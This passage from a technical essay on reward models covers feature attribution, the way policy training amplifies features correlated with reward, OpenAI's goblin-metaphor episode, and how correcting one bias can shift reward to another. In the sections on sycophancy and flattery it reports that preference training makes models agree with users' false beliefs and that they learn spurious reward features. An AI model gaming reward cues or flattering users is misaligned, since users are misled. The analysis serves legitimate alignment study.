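On several reward models that did well on benchmarks at the time, simply comparing averages gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, since the evidence covers a few models and depends on how well the rewrites isolate length. The result is still a reason for caution about single rewrites, including the longer solutions that Fein and colleagues used.

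The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Changing length can violate the first assumption. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each relevant fact and nothing for length. If GPT-4o lengthens an answer by adding two facts and shortens one by removing two, the unwanted changes have opposite signs and don't cancel. Double rewriting then credits length with 2 points that came from the facts. Reber and colleagues point out that the wording of the instruction partly determines which attribute is measured, and they check the rewrites by reading them.

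Good rewrites solve much of the problem with correlated features, but a feature's average effect still depends on which answers are tested. In the model that scores an answer 1 if it is correct or long, making an answer long raises its score only if it is wrong, and making it correct raises its score only if it is short. The average effects on set A are 0.5 for correctness and 0.4 for length, and on set B they are reversed. If an answer is already long and correct, changing either feature alone leaves the score the same, so someone who tested only such answers would conclude that neither feature affects the score.

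### Sparse autoencoders

Regression and rewriting both need someone to name the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates by itself. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's internal state h from a small number of active directions, chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

h = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ + b + e

Here dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, b is a constant and e is what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Researchers label each direction by reading the text that activates it most. If h is the state that feeds the final layer, whose weights are w, feature i contributes fᵢ·(w·dᵢ) to the score. *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (Nadaf, 2026), gives this formula. The error contributes w·e, which belongs to no feature. This term can be large even when e is small, because the autoencoder is trained to rebuild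 h as a whole, without favouring w, the one direction that determines the score.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early example, describes autoencoders with 32,000 features each, trained on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The researcher took the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reward, used a linear approximation that takes little compute to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then removed those one at a time to measure the actual change in score.

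Several features were easy to recognise. One responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for web addresses, and a group of four raised it for "Thank you" followed by "No problem". Adding that exchange to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake.

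A reader of the post then counted web addresses in the training pairs. Addresses beginning with "https" appeared only in the rejected answer 940 times and only in the chosen answer 199 times, so the labels favoured answers without links by almost five to one. This doesn't establish that the raters disliked links in general. They may have disliked made-up ones, or the links may have come with worse answers.

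The features left part of the reward unexplained. Removing the five strongest web-address features didn't close the reward gap between an answer with a link and an irrelevant fact about Paris. Sometimes another feature for nearly the same thing accounted for the missing part. A feature for repeated text explained only part of the penalty on repetition, and a second feature, active on the punctuation after the repeated text, explained much of the rest. When several features represent one property, each gets a share of the credit, so removing only one understates the property's importance.

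The post also suggests using autoencoders to check rewrites. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete its final full stop, and this reward model preferred answers with punctuation. A list of the autoencoder features that changed between the two versions would reveal the unintended change.

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained autoencoders on four newer reward models, two of them from the Skywork series. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words in an answer that most affected its score until the model's preference flipped. For the Skywork model built on Llama, a classifier that read the autoencoder's features could tell paraphrased pairs from the originals 94.6% of the time, while one that read the raw internal state was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance.

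Recognising the change was much easier than undoing it. Suppressing the features that paraphrasing had activated most restored the right preference in only 29.5% of the flipped pairs, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs from 100% to 85.8%. Both figures cover only pairs that the model had originally ranked correctly. A correction learned from all the features restored 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs but 81.3% of those in which the researchers had appended a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. The effect of an appended phrase seems to be concentrated in a few features, whereas the effect of many small word changes is spread out. Formatting is presumably more like an appended phrase. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of answers in different formats to find the formatting features in a reward model and suppresses them when it scores new answers.

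A component's direct contribution to the score needn't match the effect of changing that component, because later layers use its output and other components can make up for its loss. Only an intervention therefore shows what the score depends on. Nadaf compared the two quantities for 64 components in each of two reward models and found average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. On one pair about helpfulness, the last layer's feed-forward block contributed 5.60 points directly, but replacing its activity with that from the worse answer had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the first layer's block changed the score by 30.31 points. The correlations come from only three pairs per model, so their exact values mean little.

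### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time fails when another feature can produce the same score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. For a correct, long answer in the earlier model that scores 1 for either feature, whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it is a convention. A model that gave half a point for each feature would get the same two values for this answer.

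Shapley values also depend on how we fill in the features that haven't been added yet. Suppose the score is just φ₁ (correctness), and correctness and length are now coded +1 or −1 and match in 80% of answers, with a correlation of 0.6. If we fill in the missing feature at random, regardless of the known one, a correct, long answer gets a value of 1 for correctness and 0 for length. A conditional Shapley value instead fills in what we would expect given the known feature. If length is added first, it gets 0.6, the expected score for a long answer, which leaves 0.4 for correctness. If correctness is added first, it gets the full 1. Averaging the two orders gives 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for length, although the model never uses length.

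The conditional value is a sensible measure of what we learn about the score from knowing a feature, but it is a poor guide to which features the model uses.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used conditional Shapley values to study which properties of a pair help a reward model rank it correctly. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with a second dataset, COMMUNITY. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets, so they could compare how well the model ranked it with and without having trained on it. They then trained another small network to predict both results from 84 labelled features and the datasets' own records, and estimated the Shapley values for that network.

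These values explain a network's predictions of the reward model's success at ranking, not the reward model's scores. The predicting network's R² was 0.56 in PRISM and 0.63 in COMMUNITY for pairs the model had trained on, and 0.52 and 0.38 for unseen pairs, so it left between 37% and 62% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise, since each pair was held out only five times. Verhoeven and colleagues say that their results are associations and don't identify causes inside the model.

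In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of the reward model's scores was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward model never saw the names, so it must have picked up each model's style. People did prefer some of the models to others, so style was a useful cue, and it competes for credit with whatever made those models better. A regression on helpfulness and harmlessness would miss this kind of competing feature.

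*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) shows why an explanation of the score may also fail to explain the choices. Subtracting one answer's Shapley values from the other's works only if the choices fit a single ranking. People who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A don't fit one, and no score per answer can reproduce what they did. (Shapley values have a separate use in training, where *SCAR* (2025) gives them to tokens or spans as rewards.)

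Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model ranked unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex answer had won, and badly when it had lost. It ranked the second kind much better after training on them. A separate autoencoder analysis found that the pairs with the largest gain from training tended to have brief winning answers, sometimes a single word. The model seems to have learned a general preference for length and memorised many of the exceptions. In the two-weight learner, exceptions like these produce large errors, which pull the weight on length back down. A network that memorises an exception removes the error without changing its general preference, so length can keep credit it would otherwise have lost.

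## What does a policy learn from the credited features?

If a reward model gives length some credit, a policy trained on its scores will tend to write longer answers. How much longer the answers get, and what other behaviors the policy learns along with length, depend on the policy's update rule, which differs from the reward model's.

### The update and its baseline

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a particular prompt. Training tries to raise the average reward, J. The slope of that average with respect to the network's weights θ is

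∇J = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

where E is an average over answers sampled from the policy, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. Each sampled answer therefore moves the weights in its own direction by an amount proportional to its score. Developers usually subtract a baseline b from the score first:

Δθ = η · (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)

GRPO's advantage is r − b, where r is an answer's reward and b is the group's average reward. Every token in the answer shares this advantage because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

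Subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update, because probabilities must sum to 1 and training can't make every answer more probable at once. The baseline reduces noise. If two answers score 10 and 11 and there is no baseline, the update makes whichever answer the policy samples more probable. With a baseline of 10.5, sampling the worse answer makes it less probable.

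The quantity r − b resembles the Rescorla–Wagner error, but the baseline b is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Rescorla–Wagner prediction depends on the features present on each trial, so a noise that the rat already fears removes the error on the trials in which the light appears. Suppose the reward is 1 for a playful answer and 0 for any other, 20% of answers are playful, and every playful answer contains an exclamation mark. The baseline is 0.2, so a playful answer has an advantage of 0.8, and the update strengthens the playfulness and the exclamation mark together. Earlier learning about playfulness doesn't prevent this unless nearly every answer is already playful, which makes the advantage small.

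Some algorithms use a baseline that depends on features. Zhang notes that PPO, an older training algorithm, learns a value function that supplies a baseline for each token. The value function predicts the final reward from the text so far, so its prediction is already high after a playful opening. Subtracting this baseline still doesn't change the average update, because the prediction doesn't depend on which token comes next.

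Features can compete if the reward has a ceiling. If a reward model gives 1 to any answer that is playful, correct or both, a policy that is always playful already gets the maximum and gains nothing by also being correct. If the reward model instead gives one point for playfulness and one for correctness, a correct answer always scores one point more than an equally playful wrong one.

### Which features become more common

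Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, π₀. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. At the best compromise, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving some probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would help. Solving for π gives

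π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Now let f be 1 for answers that have some feature and 0 for the rest, and write k = 1/β for the optimisation pressure. The frequency of the feature at pressure k is

F(k) = Σ π₀·f·exp(k·r) / Σ π₀·exp(k·r)

where both sums run over all answers. The quotient rule gives its rate of change:

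dF/dk = E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r] = Cov(f, r)

Both averages are over answers from the policy at that pressure. A feature's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. For a yes-or-no feature, this covariance is F·(1 − F) times the difference in average reward between answers with the feature and answers without it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to explain why preference training can make a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs. Under light optimization pressure, agreement rises if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and the policy's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. Biologists have an older form of the same equation, in which the change in a trait's average under natural selection equals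 the covariance between the trait and fitness (*The Price equation program*, 2018). Here, exp(k·r)/Z corresponds to fitness.

Policy training changes each feature according to its covariance with the reward, regardless of whether the feature caused the reward or other features might explain it. An increase in one feature therefore doesn't reduce the increase in another. By contrast, features in a reward model share a prediction error, so training on pairs in which length and correctness conflict moves credit from one to the other. A length penalty acts on the policy through the same covariance, so it also affects any feature correlated with length.

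Under heavier pressure, a feature can become more common even if answers with it score lower on average. Suppose half of a policy's answers flatter the user. The answers without flattery all score 1, while 90% of the flattering ones score 0.5 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.75. Under light pressure (k = 0.5), flattery falls slightly, to 49% of answers. Under heavier pressure (k = 2), it rises to 85%, because the exponential gives the few top-scoring answers most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, where a larger N gives more weight to the top scorers.

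### Creature words that nobody rewarded

Suppose a reward model gives playful answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. The starting policy gives playful answers 20% of the time. Words for creatures, such as "goblin", appear in 10% of its playful answers and 1% of the rest, so 2.8% of all its answers contain one.

Answers with creature words score 0.71 on average, because 71% of them are playful, and answers without them score 0.19. The covariance between creature words and reward is 0.028 × 0.972 × 0.53, or 0.0144, so creature words start to become more common although the reward model gives no points for them. The table shows how common they become, and what happens if the reward model also adds half a point for a creature word.

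| Pressure k | Playful answers | Creature words, reward for playfulness only | Creature words, with an extra half point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.8% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 9.4% | 43.4% |
| 6 | 99% | 9.9% | 68.8% |

(The second column is for the reward without the extra half point.)

In the third column, the frequency of creature words approaches 10% and levels off. Playful answers get the same reward with or without a creature word, so the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and creature words stay in one in ten playful answers. A creature word that appears in well over 10% of playful answers needs another explanation, such as a direct reward for the word.

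The 10% limit assumes that training reaches the optimum. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a policy has a separate adjustable score for each option, plain gradient ascent makes the option that starts out more common gain on others with equal reward. If the four kinds of answer in the example each had such a score, creature words would peak at about 3.8% and then decline, because playful answers without them are nine times as common and grow faster. If the policy instead has a single adjustable tendency to be playful, and its habits within playful answers are fixed, creature words approach 10% as in the table.

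Barzdukas and colleagues built a model of that second kind. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered correctly on A and refused on B, and Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name it used. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

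The researchers found the same pattern when the two habits differed in the language of the reasoning, English or Chinese, rather than in a name. The experiment shows that an unrewarded feature can rise as much as a rewarded one, but the researchers had made the two features perfectly correlated beforehand, and ordinary habits of style are less strongly correlated.

### Where the goblins came from

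OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and an explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. In the example above, a 175% rise would take creature words from 2.8% to 7.7%, which happens when about three quarters of answers are playful. So a rise of that size could occur without any reward for the word itself.

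GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One of them, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

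OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

This is the gap in average reward from the covariance formula, measured for creature words. A positive gap predicts that the words will spread, but it doesn't show why answers containing them scored higher. In the worked example, answers with creature words score 0.53 more on average, although the reward model gives the words themselves no credit. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. That may well be right, but the comparison would look much the same if the rewards were only for playfulness. Rewriting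 each answer with an equally playful metaphor without a creature, using Reber and colleagues' double rewrites, would separate the two explanations.

### How the habit left its prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. On its own, the covariance formula predicts no change under other prompts, because it assumes the policy can choose its answers to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes a word more probable under one prompt can make it more probable under others.

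OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word, and the word becomes more common in the model's outputs. Some of those outputs then become fine-tuning data, which makes the word more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

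The formula for the optimum suggests that the effects of such a loop accumulate. If a developer trains at pressure 1, fine-tunes a model to match the result, and starts another round at pressure 1 from that model, the exponential factors multiply, so the two rounds have the same effect as one round at pressure 2. With the extra half point for creature words, the first round takes them from 2.8% to 7.4%, the second to 16.6%, and the fourth to 43.4%. A KL penalty limits how far each round can move from its own starting point, but it doesn't limit the total change across rounds.

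In March 2026, after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Mother Jones reports that it begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures unambiguously relevant to the user's question. The instruction reduces the use of these words without changing what the model learned, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

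In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested what determines how far a habit like this spreads. They fine-tuned two small language models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, under one of 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They did the same for three other behaviours, training 120 models in all. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved this state, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

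When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. Zhao and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to its answers before training. Mentions under the other prompts fell to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. Inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted trait in the training prompt, similarly relies on confining the trait to that prompt.

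Zhao and colleagues' results for a prompt called Playful Mentor can be reconciled with OpenAI's. Goblins learned under that prompt mostly stayed there, appearing at a rate 61.9 percentage points above the average under other prompts. OpenAI reported that mentions rose in the same proportion, and a habit can triple in ordinary conversations and still be rare there. The feedback loop may also have made the goblins less confined to one prompt. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model about goblins with no system prompt, and then again under another prompt, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Creature words in general fine-tuning data could have had a similar effect on GPT-5.5. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblins by demonstration, while OpenAI's began with a reward.

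### Spreading one score over an answer

Many researchers have tried to assign credit more precisely by working out which words contributed to an answer's score. The simpler method, which gives every token the whole answer's advantage, is already correct on average. A filler phrase gets credit in good answers and blame in bad ones, and over enough samples the two cancel unless the phrase affects the score. More precise token credit therefore mainly reduces noise, which can make training much faster.

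*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score among tokens in proportion to their attention weights, which determine how much the model's last layer draws on each token when it computes the score. If an answer scores 2 and "rightly" has 15% of the attention, the word gets 0.3. *SCAR* argues that attention weights aren't designed to measure contributions, that the last layer's weights leave out what earlier layers contribute, and that weights can't be negative, so a harmful phrase in a good answer still gets credit.

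SCAR assigns credit using Shapley values. It divides the answer into tokens, phrases or sentences, blanks out some of them, and asks the reward model to score the rest. Suppose "As you rightly suspected" scores 0.2 alone, the explanation that follows it scores 1.0 alone, and the two together score 1.8. The opening adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.5, and the explanation gets 1.3. An answer with many parts has too many combinations to try, so SCAR groups neighbouring parts and approximates the values. It reports faster training and higher final rewards than attention-based credit on three tasks. However, the reward model has to score answers with gaps, which are unlike the answers it was trained on.

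Both papers prove that their method leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The parts add up to the original score, so every complete answer keeps its place in the ranking. This guarantee is useful if the reward is right, but it also means the methods can't change which features the policy ends up with. In the creature example, the optimum depends only on each answer's total reward, so creature words would reach the same percentages however finely the score was divided.

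### When the parts have their own rewards

More recent methods start from several rewards and assign each to the part of the answer it concerns. Zhai and colleagues have the policy reread its own answer twice, once with all the information that the checking programs use and once without one program's information, such as the error message from a database query. The method measures how much the policy's predictions change at each token. It then distributes half of the advantage from that program's reward in proportion to the change and spreads the other half evenly across tokens.

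On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.2% over six tests, against 71.6% for a method that normalises each reward separately but gives every token the same share. The gain disappeared when Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens, so it depended on which tokens received the credit. Learning speed improved more than final accuracy. In a tool-calling task, the model produced the required format in 97% of cases after 10 training steps, compared with 2% and 4% for the two methods with uniform credit.

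The method also made answers to the database questions 40% shorter than under uniform credit with a 3-billion-parameter model, although no one had rewarded brevity. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the method giving less credit to reasoning that doesn't affect the query. The method would still spread a reward for length equally over all tokens, since every token adds to length. Zhai and colleagues also warn that optimising rewards more efficiently makes it easier to optimise the wrong ones.

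*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses answers that end in several separately checkable values. In one task, a model reasons about a product listing, then states the package's weight, its dimensions, and whether it folds. If the first two are wrong and the third is right, ordinary training penalises the reasoning about folding along with everything else. AnchorCredit calculates a separate advantage for each value and uses the policy's attention to link the value to the sentences before it. A sentence clearly linked to one value receives that value's advantage. If a sentence is linked to several values whose advantages have opposite signs, the most strongly linked value determines its advantage. A sentence with no clear link keeps the advantage of the whole answer.

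The total error in predicted weights fell from 30.9% to 25.1% of the true total, and the error in dimensions fell from 22.5% to 19.7%. Averaged over three training runs for each method, the weight error fell less, from 28.4% to 26.1%, which is probably a better guide. Correcting only the credit for the stated values barely reduced the weight error. Nearly all the improvement came from the reasoning sentences, where ordinary training doesn't identify which value a sentence served. The method's links between sentences and values agreed with another model's labels 92% of the time, but keyword matching alone reached 90%.

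Where there is only one reward, *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates how much the final answer depends on each part of a solution. It replaces one calculation or sentence at a time with blank tokens and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. Parts whose removal causes a larger drop get a larger weight in the update. On school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points in three small models, though only one of the gains was statistically significant at the end of training. Reversing the weights did worse than uniform credit in all three. In 3.5% of cases, removing a part made the answer more probable, and uniform credit would have strengthened those parts whenever the answer was right.

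### Two features in the same words

These methods separate credit between features when the features appear in different tokens or when a program can check each one separately. Creature words and playfulness meet neither condition. In "Ovens are filthy little goblins", the word "goblins" makes the sentence playful, and the Nerdy reward gave both features a single score.

Even a perfect experiment on one phrase measures its causal effect only relative to a chosen alternative. According to Zhang, such an experiment requires researchers to return the model to exactly the state it was in before the phrase, continue once with the phrase and once with the alternative, and compare the average rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a playful answer, and the goblin phrase is the only playful thing in it. Compared with "ovens get dirty", the phrase gets a credit of 1. Compared with "ovens are grubby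 little dictators", which is also playful, it gets 0. The second comparison shows that the reward doesn't depend on the goblins, but researchers have to suspect that goblins might matter before they can choose it.

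## Does removing one bias shift credit to another?

Developers who find that a reward model credits length can try to remove that credit. Whether the policy then improves depends on which other features correlate with length in the policy's own answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case where the correction shifts optimisation to another spurious feature correlated with length. Developers often find biases only after training and correct them one at a time, so each correction carries this risk.

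### Subtracting a feature from the reward

The simplest correction measures the reward's linear reliance on length, g₁, over a fixed set of test answers, and subtracts it:

r′ = r − g₁·φ₁

where φ₁ is length. On those same answers, the corrected reward's reliance on length is exactly zero, and its reliance on every other listed feature hasn't changed. The correction therefore always passes this check, but the policy doesn't write the test answers.

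Suppose r = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, where φ₂ is how confident an answer sounds and φ₃ is how correct it is, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Users want only correctness, so the true reward is φ₃. The features are uncorrelated in the test answers, so g₁ is 1 and the corrected reward is φ₂ + φ₃.

The features may be correlated differently in the starting policy's answers. Let ρ₁₂ be the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, and ρ₁₃ the correlation between length and correctness. Assume confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. If the features follow a normal distribution, training with a KL penalty shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward then changes average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and average correctness by −ρ₁₃/β. The table uses β = 1.

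| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another spurious feature moved |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

This is essentially the proof of the paper's main theorem. The original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and the test answers are the same in every row, and only the starting policy differs. Any score computed from the test answers, such as ranking accuracy, a win rate or a correlation with the true reward, must therefore also be the same. Testers can't use such a score to distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if they know the true reward of every test answer. The theorem establishes that these cases exist but not that they are common.

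Confidence falls in the substitution row, but this still counts as substitution because the researchers' definition includes any movement in another spurious feature, up or down, as long as the true reward doesn't improve. The policy would become more confident when length is no longer rewarded, as the word "substitution" suggests, only if length and confidence were negatively correlated in its answers. That is plausible, because hedging adds words. With ρ₁₂ at −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5.

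Confidence can also gain credit when the three features are uncorrelated, because developers often divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep training stable. The correction lowers the standard deviation from √3 to √2, so a unit of confidence adds 0.71 to the scaled reward instead of 0.58. Dividing every reward by the same number leaves rankings unchanged, so this doesn't affect ranking accuracy either.

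The choice of test answers matters too, because real rewards aren't weighted sums. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward also depends on the square of length, and longer answers tend to be slightly more correct. The measured reliance on length is 1.0 for answers of average length, and subtracting it lowers the true reward by 0.10. For answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the measured reliance is −1.40, so subtracting it adds reward for length and raises the true reward by 0.14.

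### Comparing the trained policies

The paper's remedy is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare their answers. The comparison measures the change in true reward and in each spurious feature other than the one corrected. A second theorem states that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how the researchers define the outcomes.

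Applying it is harder, because someone has to measure the true reward, or a stand-in such as factual accuracy, and choose which features to track. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting policies of different origin. They suggest a short reinforcement learning run or best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A clean result rules out substitution only among the tracked features.

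If the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known, weighting each answer by exp(r/β) estimates the trained policy's averages without training it. The estimate is poor if the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely produces, which is when reward hacking is most worrying.

### What a length penalty did

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

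| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged. The penalty therefore caused the shift, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

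The results are weaker evidence about why accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may simply leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. In that case, the loss is mostly due to overcorrection, and the rise in confidence is a side effect. The penalty also may not have been correcting a real bias, since Fein and colleagues found that recent Skywork models already score long correct solutions lower than short ones. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage that common checks miss, but it is weaker evidence that removing an existing length bias would do the same.

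A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post, so rewarding brevity could favour endorsement. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, there was no reliable link with length. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the policy gave in to users.

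### Published corrections under optimisation

The researchers also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal state.

On open-ended prompts from the benchmark AlpacaEval, the fitted curve reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but that figure pools answers to different prompts. Within prompts, the four recent reward models all ended up preferring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics, all five models ended up preferring longer answers. Win rates adjusted for length fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by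 3.6 points in one case. Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving results for four of the five models.

The paper then surveys 30 published corrections for reward models and preference training. The true reward fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the two that the researchers retested. Studies of twelve others reported an improvement in trained policies, but not how a stated list of other spurious features had changed. Studies of the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the studies measured a trained policy's confidence, although a length penalty can be expected to discourage hedging. By the paper's standard, none of the corrections has been shown to remove a bias cleanly, though some may well have done so.

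### Separating causes from everything else

Subtracting a feature requires naming it first. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. An encoder splits the reward model's internal state into two parts, and the final layer computes the score from the first part alone. A small adversary network is trained to predict the raters' choices from the second part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. The method also limits how much information the first part can hold and requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original state.

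To test this, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. A reward model that relied only on the phrase would be right 80% of the time. On test pairs in which the phrase carried no information, a standard reward model trained on this data was 11.4 points less accurate than the same model trained on clean data. The drop was 4.0 points for a model that only limits information and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

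That is good evidence of robustness to one planted feature, but the training objective doesn't by itself separate causes from correlates, because the raters' choices are the only supervision. If length predicts those choices, the adversary can use it, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from the second part. Nothing directly pushes the encoder to keep length out of the first part, which determines the score. The limit on information may discard length when correctness already predicts the same choices. But length can stay in the first part if it adds predictive power beyond correctness, as it does when raters really prefer longer answers.

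The evaluation of CausalRM comes closer than those of most corrections to the test that *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends, because it trained policies on a task with a known true reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO against each reward model and checked its final answers. Average accuracy on two mathematics tests was 66.9% before reinforcement learning, 67.8% with the standard reward model, and 74.0% with CausalRM. With the reward model that only limits information, accuracy fell to 48.0% and the predicted reward diverged from the true one. That model had still ranked test pairs almost as accurately as the standard one (66.1% against 67.9%).

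The test for length bias grouped solutions by length and compared the groups' average rewards. For CausalRM, these averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The comparison again pools different problems, and it describes the reward model's scores on existing solutions rather than what the trained policy wrote.

### Fixing neurons at their median

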